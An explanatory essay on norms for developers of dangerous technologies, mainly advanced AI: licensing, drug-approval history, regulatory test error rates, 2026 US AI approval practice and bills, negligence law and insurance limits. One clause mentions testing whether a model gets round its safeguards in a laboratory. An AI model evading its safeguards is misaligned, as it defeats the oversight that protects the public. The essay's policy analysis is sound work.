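# Norms for developers of powerful and dangerous technologies, and what justifies them

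## What it means to put others at risk by building something

Some organisations build things that could seriously harm people who had no say in the matter, such as nuclear reactors, engineered organisms and advanced AI systems. The developer of such a technology is the organisation that builds it and decides whether to release it, not the people who later use it. Legislators, courts, philosophers and developers themselves have proposed norms for developers. A norm is a rule or standard of conduct, and can come from law, custom or the developer's own policy. The main candidates are licences (permission a developer must obtain before acting), duties of care (to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm), precautionary rules (which permit or require restrictions before anyone has proved the danger) and published safety rules that outsiders audit.

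In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) describes a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives. They reach a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car, and the passenger says no.

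Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the AI model GPT-5. The taxi example stipulates a probability of catastrophe, but nobody had a reliable one for the release. The stakes were also far larger, up to eight billion lives by Häggström's reckoning. And Altman, unlike the driver, had asked few or none of the people at risk for their consent. Häggström thinks all these differences strengthen Altman's duty to hold back. The point about stakes is the weakest, because the good a useful product might do is also far greater than saving five minutes in traffic.

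The taxi case is also less troubling because everyone who might die is in the car. The passengers are customers who can see the bridge and would gain the five minutes, and the driver would die with them. A reactor or an engineered virus endangers people who never bought anything and are more like the ship's crew than the taxi's passengers.

### Imposing a risk

Real companies do put people at risk without asking them. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes Google's tests of self-driving taxis in Chandler, Arizona. In December 2018 some residents were slashing the cars' tyres, throwing rocks at them and waving guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said that he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his mother complained, "They didn't ask us". The trial harmed none of the protesters, but an experimental self-driving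 car killed a woman in Tempe, also in Arizona.

Maheshwari and Nyholm define imposing a risk as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else, whether or not it then happens. The family in Chandler bore what the philosopher Judith Thomson called a "pure risk", one that never turned into harm, and it still makes sense to ask whether the company wronged them. If only actual injuries counted, a developer could respond to every complaint by waiting to see whether anyone was hurt.

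Risk imposition in this sense covers many activities, including driving to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) therefore distinguishes between risks people take on themselves, risks others impose on them with their acceptance, and risks others impose on them without it. Intention also matters. Throwing a brick at someone from a tall building is morally different from throwing one without checking who is below, and it is hard to see how a probability could capture the difference.

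The measure that engineers and economists use most is expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. In the taxi example, a 1% chance of four deaths comes to 0.04 expected deaths. Many specialists call this product "the risk", a usage that entered risk analysis with the influential Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Expected harm lets people compare very different dangers, such as a common small accident and a rare large one.

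Expected harm ignores how danger is divided among people. Suppose that someone must either expose one person to a 0.9 probability of death or expose each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so a rule that minimises expected deaths requires exposing the single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the opposite choice, sparing any one individual so high a risk, as a morally reasonable position that the rule forbids, so people can agree on the probabilities and still reasonably disagree about what to do.

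### Norms and their grounds

People who argue about developers often conflate which norm a developer should follow with what justifies that norm. A norm's ground is the kind of reason that justifies it, and three grounds recur in the debate.

- On the ground of safety, a norm is justified because it protects people from harm.
- On the ground of fairness, a norm is justified because it shares risks and benefits fairly among the people concerned.
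- On the ground of collective consent, a norm is justified because those whom a decision affects must agree to it, through a procedure that binds them all, including those who object.

The complaints from Chandler were of roughly three kinds. Residents feared that the cars made the streets unsafe, and a lower accident rate would answer that. The father objected to being used to help a company learn. A safer car would only partly answer him, and running the trial in the neighbourhoods where the company's engineers live might help more. The mother objected that nobody had asked, and a town vote could meet her complaint even if the cars became no safer.

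People can support the same norm for different reasons. An engineer may favour licences for reactors because inspectors catch bad designs, while a neighbour of the plant favours them because the licensing hearing is the only place where anyone will listen to her. The difference would matter if inspectors turned out to catch nothing, because only the neighbour would still have her reason to support licensing. Conversely, two people who care only about safety can disagree over whether licences or the threat of lawsuits would prevent more deaths, which is largely a question of fact.

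Some developers concede the point about consent while defending their record on safety. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, 2025). Better testing at Anthropic would not change the fact that no one elected them. Häggström also discusses what probability of catastrophe is acceptable separately from whether the public has consented to it.

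### Why customers and courts may not be enough

Customers shun dangerous products and courts punish careless firms, so developers may not need special norms. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident liability, Shavell (2005) works out when pressure from customers is enough. Suppose that a firm spends *x* on care for each unit it makes, that an accident costs *h*, and that the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. If making the unit costs *c* and buyers bear their own losses, a well-informed buyer treats the full price as *c + x + p(x)h*. Firms compete to minimize that sum, so even without help from the law they choose the level of care that is best for society.

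The result depends on buyers knowing how risky each firm's product is, and on the victims being the buyers. If buyers know only the average risk across an industry, a careful firm cannot charge more than a careless one, and in Shavell's model firms then spend nothing on care unless they are liable for accidents. When the victims are strangers, the price that the buyer considers leaves out the expected harm to them, *p(x)h*, and so understates the product's full cost.

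In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, but placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that incentives are misaligned, because those best placed to reduce the risks are not those who stand to suffer most. This finding reflects expert opinion, though it agrees with what the economic model predicts for strangers.

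Punishment after the fact works by making firms expect to pay, but Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that this expectation weakens when victims may never sue or the firm could not pay in full. After the largest accidents, the firm would almost certainly be unable to cover the full amount. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a document from the campaigning organisation the Future of Life Institute, supports stricter liability but warns that one failure of a powerful AI system could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. Some harms also cannot be repaired, however rich the company is. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* holds that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair.

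The developer usually knows more about the danger than anyone else, and sometimes outsiders do not know that there is a danger. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but Häggström recalls that they ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The project's leaders went ahead with the test in July 1945 without knowing, as physicists now do, that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Because the programme was secret, nobody outside it could object. Yet the developer's better knowledge is an awkward argument for regulation. In Shavell's model, the regulator's ignorance is one reason why official rules also miss the right level of care, and it is generally better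 to use rules and liability together.

### The release case

A single invented example makes it easier to compare the norms and the grounds. A developer is about to release a new technology. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the release leads to an accident that kills a million people. If there is no accident, nobody dies. Against this stands a large benefit, spread over many people. The expected harm is

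1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths.

The figures are invented for illustration. Saeri and colleagues class physical harm from AI as catastrophic when it causes more than a million deaths. Their experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. Those estimates can't be used to judge the 1 in 10,000 figure, because they cover whole categories of risk rather than single releases, and their definition of "catastrophic" also includes financial losses above $100 billion and grave damage to institutions.

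The example also simplifies by treating the probability as known. Strictly speaking, probabilities are known only for textbook devices such as fair dice and coins, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes. The figure of 100 also needs careful handling, because the release would cause either no deaths, which is overwhelmingly likely, or a million.

If a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, the risk to each person depends on who the victims could be. If they could be anyone among the world's 8 billion people, each person's chance of dying is 1/10,000 × 1,000,000/8,000,000,000, or 1 in 80 million. If they would be the million residents of a known city, each resident's chance is 1 in 10,000, which is 8,000 times higher, and everyone else's is zero. Expected deaths are 100 in both cases.

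Whether the variants differ morally depends partly on when one judges them. One can judge a choice ex ante, by the prospects people face beforehand, or ex post, by how things turn out for them. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses an example by the philosopher Johann Frick in which the two judgements differ. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child, independently of the others, a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child beforehand and the second is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Every child therefore does better ex ante with the second vaccine, but about a thousand children will die, and ex post each of them will have lost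 far more than the use of a leg.

Frick and Rüger argue as contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one affected could reasonably reject. They therefore compare individuals' complaints rather than adding them up. Frick judges ex ante and prefers the second vaccine. But he would reject a third, which cures 999,000 children and is certain to fail for a thousand whose names the doctors already have. If a computer fault erased the list of names, the same thousand children would still die, and Rüger cannot see why losing the list should make the vaccine permissible. A more recent article, *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues instead that contractualists should give priority to complaints that they know belong to actual people, so two policies with equal expected losses may not be equally easy to justify.

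The release case does not closely match any of the vaccine cases. Under the second vaccine, the children's risks are independent, so some of them will almost certainly die, whereas in the release case the risks are correlated and almost certainly nobody will die. If the accident happens, a million people die in both variants, but the variants differ greatly ex ante. As with the thousand children on the list, the developer can identify the city's residents beforehand, so it could ask for their consent. Unlike those children, the residents are not doomed, since each has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of being unharmed.

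## Licences, or permission before building and releasing

A developer that needs a licence commits an offence by acting without one, whatever the outcome. For example, a company that sells an unapproved drug breaks the law even if every patient recovers. Officials can also refuse a licence to a firm that could never pay for the harm it might do, before it puts anyone at risk.

Several weaker arrangements resemble licences. With registration, a developer enters its name or product on an official list, and the official who keeps the list cannot refuse. With notification, the developer tells an authority what it plans to do and may go ahead unless the authority objects in time. With certification, a trusted body states that a product meets some standard, and in its pure form sellers may still offer uncertified products. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued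 that certifying doctors would give patients the information they need and leave them free to hire someone uncertified. He allowed that the case for licences is better when the harm falls on third parties, as when an incompetent doctor sets off an epidemic.

A regulator can order a recall only after a product has been released. American carmakers certify their own cars, and the federal regulator tests some of them later and can order a recall, whereas European authorities must approve each type of car before anyone may sell it. A recall works only if the maker can get the product back, and a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, cannot retrieve the copies. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut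 them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). That duty is closer to a recall power than to a licence, because a developer could meet it without asking anyone's permission to release.

### How the United States licenses drugs

American drug law moved from notification to licensing in 1962. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than a hundred people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

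Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe limb defects in some 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the 1938 law to keep it off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its safety data were inadequate. The scandal still led Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Previously, a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not object. Now it had to wait for the FDA's approval and prove that the drug worked.

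The company now bears the burden of proof at every stage. Before giving a new drug to people, it must file its laboratory and animal results with the FDA, which then has 30 days to stop the trial. Testing usually starts with a few dozen volunteers, to find a tolerable dose, then moves to perhaps a few hundred patients, and then to trials that can include several thousand. For approval, the law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The FDA long took this to mean at least two convincing trials, but since 1997 the law has expressly allowed it to accept one trial with supporting evidence.

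FDA approval of a drug covers a particular product, its manufacture and the uses on its label. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not freely promote it for them. (A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of intended uses, which makes it much harder to decide what its developer should have to prove.) The FDA can withdraw an approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, if the evidence that it works no longer holds up, or if the application contained false statements. The company is entitled to a hearing first. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately only if the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, as the secretary did in 1977 with the diabetes drug phenformin.

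The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The FDA asked expert panels to review these drugs, and by 1984 it had dealt with roughly 3,400 products and judged about 1,050 of them ineffective.

### What the drug licence cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how the 1962 amendments had affected patients. American companies had introduced about 41 new chemical entities a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, and fitted it to the earlier years. The model predicted no such fall, and he attributed the whole gap between the predicted and actual numbers to the law. He then estimated the value of the missing drugs from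 what people had been willing to pay for new drugs in the past. He compared this with the money patients saved by no longer buying drugs that didn't work, and found that the losses were far greater. He estimated that the amendments hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on all their drug purchases.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins disputed the calculation in the same journal in 1975. One difficulty is that the number of new drugs had been falling since about 1959, before the amendments existed. Another is that Peltzman inferred a drug's worth from how much of it doctors prescribed and at what price, but Congress had acted because it thought doctors could not tell which drugs worked. When the FDA reviewed older drugs, it found nearly a third of the products ineffective. However, it counted every product equally, including many minor combinations, whereas Peltzman weighted new substances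 by their sales, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

A comparison with Britain gives a better idea of the law's effect, because British controls were looser in the 1960s and British companies faced the same scientific difficulties. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. They concluded that the amendments had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug. So the licence was probably expensive, as Peltzman argued, but it probably didn't cause the entire decline, as he also claimed.

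None of these studies convincingly estimates the harm from disasters that the stricter rules may have prevented. A single disaster like thalidomide could do more harm than years of missing out on new sedatives, and eight years of data are too few to show how often such disasters would otherwise have happened.

### What happens when the test is wrong

A licensing body will approve some dangerous technologies and reject some safe ones. Suppose developers submit 1,000 AI models, 10 of them dangerous, and the regulator's test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones.

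| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Licensed | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| All models | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The regulator lets one dangerous model through and blocks about 50 safe ones. Only 15% of the blocked models are dangerous, so most developers who complain about a refusal will be right that their model is safe. But the test cuts the proportion of dangerous models on the market from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940.

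Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how much good the models would do. Suppose each dangerous model carries the same risk as in the release case, an expected harm of 100 deaths, and the safe ones carry none. Blocking nine dangerous models then prevents 900 expected deaths, but the world loses the benefits of all 58.5 blocked models. The test is worthwhile if the average model's benefits are worth less than 900/58.5, or about 15 lives. If the developers of safe models can fix their paperwork and reapply, losing only a tenth of the benefit to delay, that threshold rises to about 65 lives.

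A stricter test may not be better. One that catches 99% of dangerous models but fails 20% of safe ones would prevent another 90 expected deaths compared with the original test, but would also block another 149 models. The extra strictness is therefore worthwhile only if a model's benefits are worth less than 0.6 of a life. Letting developers retake the test also increases the risk. If attempts are independent, a dangerous model has a 19% chance of passing the original test within two attempts, compared with 10% on the first.

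Regulators have reason to choose the strict test anyway. When an official approves a dangerous product, the victims and their lawyers know whom to blame, but people who die because a drug never reached the market usually don't know that it could have existed.

The calculation also assumes that someone knows the error rates. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the side effect affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients. By the same rule, showing that the chance of catastrophe per release is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 harmless releases. AI regulators will never have such a record, so they will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or gets round its safeguards in a laboratory.

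### The firm, the training run, the model or the release

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies made the best-known early case for licensing AI in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They saw three difficulties with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a model safe once people are using it, and models spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report so that officials know what is being built, and some means of enforcement, which might include licences to deploy a model or even to develop one. They also warned that such rules could entrench the leading companies.

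Two months earlier, Altman had told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. The idea soon lost support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a later consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks, which is a much lighter duty than obtaining a licence.

Licensing a model's release is closest to drug approval, and it lets the regulator test a finished product. But unlike a drug, which has no effect until someone takes it, a model can be used inside the company months before release, and thieves can steal it in that time. Licensing the training run would catch the danger earlier, but before training, nobody knows what the model will be able to do. The rule therefore needs a proxy for danger, and officials have generally used the amount of computation.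 President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, although they needed no permission to begin.

Nuclear regulators have long approved reactors in stages. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs one. The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows the risk of leaving a decisive question until late. The plant was nearly complete in 1983 when the local county concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. The owner spent more than $5 billion on the plant and never sold commercial power from it. An AI developer that has already paid for a training run would press a regulator hard to approve the result.

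In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies rather than individual models. A model's abilities depend increasingly on what happens after the main training run, including how much computation it uses while answering, so a threshold based on training will miss some dangerous models and catch harmless ones. Many of the risks also depend on how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its weights or what it lets its unreleased models do. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, possibly $1 billion a year or more, which would exempt start-ups and universities.

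Their argument is about whom to regulate, and the rules they have in mind are lighter than a licence. A stricter version might resemble bank regulation, under which a bank needs a charter to open and then has to admit examiners who check how it is run. But a firm's good record doesn't guarantee that its next model will be safe. A spending threshold also misses a small company that finds a cheap way to match the leaders, or one that copies a leading model by training on its answers. Rules for firms therefore suit continuing matters such as security and internal use, but releasing a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster would still need its own decision.

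### How Washington came to approve AI models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the United States got something close to a licensing system without passing a law to create one. The fullest account is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. The center is a liberal think tank that opposes the administration, but the main events it describes are dated and public.

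In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to hack computer systems. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for frontier models. It disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Congress designed export controls to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign countries, and they include no procedure for judging whether a product is safe to release at home.

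OpenAI had planned to open its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards a general release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to go ahead. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework, and on 3 August the White House was inviting AI companies to review it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The White House did not publish the text.

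The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. It lacked the defining feature of a licence, because Congress had passed no law that made an unapproved release an offence. But a competitor had lost its market two weeks earlier, and the Center infers that OpenAI complied out of fear. OpenAI itself described the preview as part of its continuing engagement with the government. Either way, OpenAI waited for approval with no public standard to meet and no formal route of appeal. Drug companies have more protection, because the FDA works from a published legal standard and must offer a hearing before it withdraws an approval.

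The practice of requiring approval before release seems to have continued after the summer. When Congress returned in September, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called federal AI governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). At the end of that month, Trump and six companies agreed on voluntary safety commitments, which Duball took as a sign that the country would stick to self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and Fable models are on public sale again. Yet in a 4 December survey of the proposals before Congress, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) described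 a bill requiring approval before release as a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

### Three proposals in Congress

That bill is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The House of Representatives has two competing proposals. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The second, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican. None of the three is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave states free to pass stricter rules.

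| | MONITOR | FRONTIER | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The government, by withholding approval | The government, if it finds the model dangerous | The Commerce Secretary |
| What the developer must do | Obtain approval before release | Publish a safety framework and undergo audits, with no binding federal safety standard | Meet government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |

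Only MONITOR is a licensing law in the full sense. FRONTIER and SAFE AI are closer to the 1938 drug law, since they let officials step in to stop a product. In other respects SAFE AI goes further than MONITOR, and Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three. It would apply even to models that a company uses only internally. It would also let the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Because such rules govern how a company develops models as well as what it releases, SAFE AI combines product licensing with Ball and Ramakrishnan's regulation of firms.

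The burden of proof also matters to the Act's sponsors. Celeste Maloy, the Republican among them, said that companies building the most powerful systems "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, except for the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model, which would begin almost immediately. In the meantime, the government could halt a model without yet having the standards or routine tests it would use to decide when to do so.

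MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private organisations for testing, so someone has to decide which ones are competent and independent. An earlier version of the FRONTIER proposal would have required these auditors, but not the developers, to get a licence from CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A developer that broke the rules would have faced a penalty of $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

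### Capture, delay and political abuse

Economists have long suspected that established companies like licences because licences keep competitors out. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. The drug law offers some support. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the stricter rules after 1962 sharply reduced research productivity at smaller American drug companies. Large companies also lost some productivity, but gained enough sales from reduced competition to make up for it. This makes Altman's 2023 call for licences look suspicious, since OpenAI could afford the legal costs of getting one.

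Supporters of licensing can reply that the rules need not apply to small firms. All the current proposals concentrate on the most advanced models, whereas Thomas's small drug companies had to run the same trials as everyone else. It's also unclear that the leading AI companies still want strict rules. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than before. If so, the danger of capture lies at least as much in lenient rules as in barriers to entry, and exempting small companies does nothing to prevent lenient rules. Government testers might help, since they don't depend on developers for their fees, although an official who hopes for a job at a developer also has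 a reason to be lenient.

Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by delay, which a shortage of staff alone can cause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test before release will constrain developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with the releases. The FDA had too few reviewers to keep up until 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, they estimated that drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn took away about 56,000 years. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a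 deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier AI developers, few enough that government assessors might work faster than a new industry of private ones. The government held up the general release of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks, while the FDA's target for reviewing an ordinary new drug is ten months. A two-week delay is a small loss if the product is good, but it leaves very little time to discover a rare danger.

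Another objection is that whoever holds the licensing power could abuse it for political ends. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or who delays one company's release while approving that of a competitor in which his family has invested. The Center has no evidence that either has happened. It points out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it applied the export controls, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

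Its remedy is a licensing power with limits. Congress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but the executive would have to disclose its reasons and answer to the courts, and Congress might be able to overrule it. A president already has this discretion through export controls, so refusing to pass a licensing law would leave the power in place without the limits.

In drug approval, such limits seem to work slowly. In 2011 the health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to let girls of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. In 2013, ten years after the company first applied to sell the pill over the counter, a federal judge found that the secretary's decision was political and had no scientific justification, and ordered the government to lift the restriction. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a case ended, and a developer that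 needs the same officials to approve its next model may prefer not to sue.

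## Duties of care and liability for harm

Under a duty of care, a developer can decide to release a product without prior approval, but it must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. If it does not, a court can make it pay for the resulting harm.

The modern duty of care comes from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which the House of Lords held by three votes to two that manufacturers owe this duty to the people who consume their products. In 1928, a friend bought May Donoghue a bottle of ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland. Donoghue said that the remains of a snail floated out of the bottle and that she fell ill. Her friend had paid, so Donoghue had no contract with the café and sued the manufacturer instead. The parties eventually settled, and no court ruled on whether there had been a snail. Lord Atkin's judgment also set out a broader principle, that everyone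 must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone they should foresee their acts would closely and directly affect.

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a developer skips a standard security test, thieves steal its model and use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to people like the patient, that a reasonable developer would have run the test, that the test would probably have prevented the death, and that they suffered a loss that the law compensates. The causal link must also be fairly direct, and a court might well decide that the thieves' actions broke it.

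Because a claimant must prove damage, a careless developer that harms nobody is not liable in negligence. In the release case, the chance of an accident that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000, so even the most careless developer will almost certainly harm nobody and avoid liability.

### The Hand formula

Judges and juries decide what a reasonable developer would have done. The American judge Learned Hand gave the question a mathematical form in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that its owner's duty to keep someone on board depended on the burden of doing so, *B*, the probability that the barge would break loose, *P*, and the size of the loss if it did, *L*. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

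*B < P × L*.

The right-hand side is expected harm. If a precaution reduces the probability without eliminating it, *B* should be compared with the expected harm the precaution prevents.

American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that price the accident in the release case would do $10 trillion of harm, and the expected harm is

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $1 billion.

Suppose a $200 million precaution would halve the probability of the accident. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. A second $200 million precaution that halved the remaining risk would prevent another $250 million, so the formula requires that too. A third would prevent only $125 million, so the developer could skip it without being negligent. There would still be a 1 in 40,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, and if it happened, their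 families would have no claim in negligence because the developer had taken reasonable care.

One could also apply the formula to the release itself, treating cancellation as a precaution and the lost benefit as its burden. But courts usually ask whether a company made and sold its product carefully, and seldom whether it should have sold that kind of product at all.

A developer's incentive to take precautions depends heavily on how much courts award for a death. In *Dollars and Death* (2005), Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein pointed out that regulators try to value the loss of life itself, whereas American courts mostly compensate families for lost income. If courts awarded an average of $3 million per death, halving the risk with the $200 million precaution would save the developer only $150 million in expected damages. Even a developer that could pay every claim would then save money by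 skipping the precaution.

### When the developer cannot pay

No developer could pay every claim. Suppose this one has $50 billion in assets. The accident would do 200 times that much harm, but the developer can lose only what it owns. If it has to pay whenever the accident happens, its expected payment is 1/10,000 × $50 billion, or $5 million. Halving the probability would reduce that by $2.5 million but cost $200 million. The threat of damages would make the precaution worth buying only for a firm with at least $4 trillion to lose.

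The gap is slightly smaller under negligence law, because a developer that takes the required precaution owes nothing if the accident still happens. Taking the precaution therefore saves the developer the whole $5 million, but that is only a fortieth of the cost. The law of damages gives executives very little reason to take the precaution beyond any concern they may have for strangers or the company's reputation.

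The rules of proof weaken the threat further. A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. A developer might skip a precaution that would have halved the risk of an accident. Half of such accidents would have happened anyway, so on those figures alone the probability that the breach caused this one is exactly 50%, and the claim fails. Investigators might discover how the accident happened, which could settle the matter either way, but an accident that kills a million people may leave little evidence.

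### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear industry

A law could require developers to insure against the harm they might do. An insurer that covered the full $10 trillion would charge at least $1 billion for the release, but about $500 million less if the developer took the precaution, so the developer would take it. This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless developers the same price.

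The bigger difficulty is that no insurer could honour the policy. The broker Aon estimated the total capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, at about $715 billion at the end of 2024. Even if they used all of it to insure this one release, the precaution would cost far more than it saved them.

| Who pays for the accident | The most they can lose | Expected saving from the $200 million precaution |
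|---|---|---|
| The developer | $50 billion | $2.5 million |
| All the world's reinsurers | $715 billion | $36 million |
| Someone who could pay in full | $10 trillion | $500 million |

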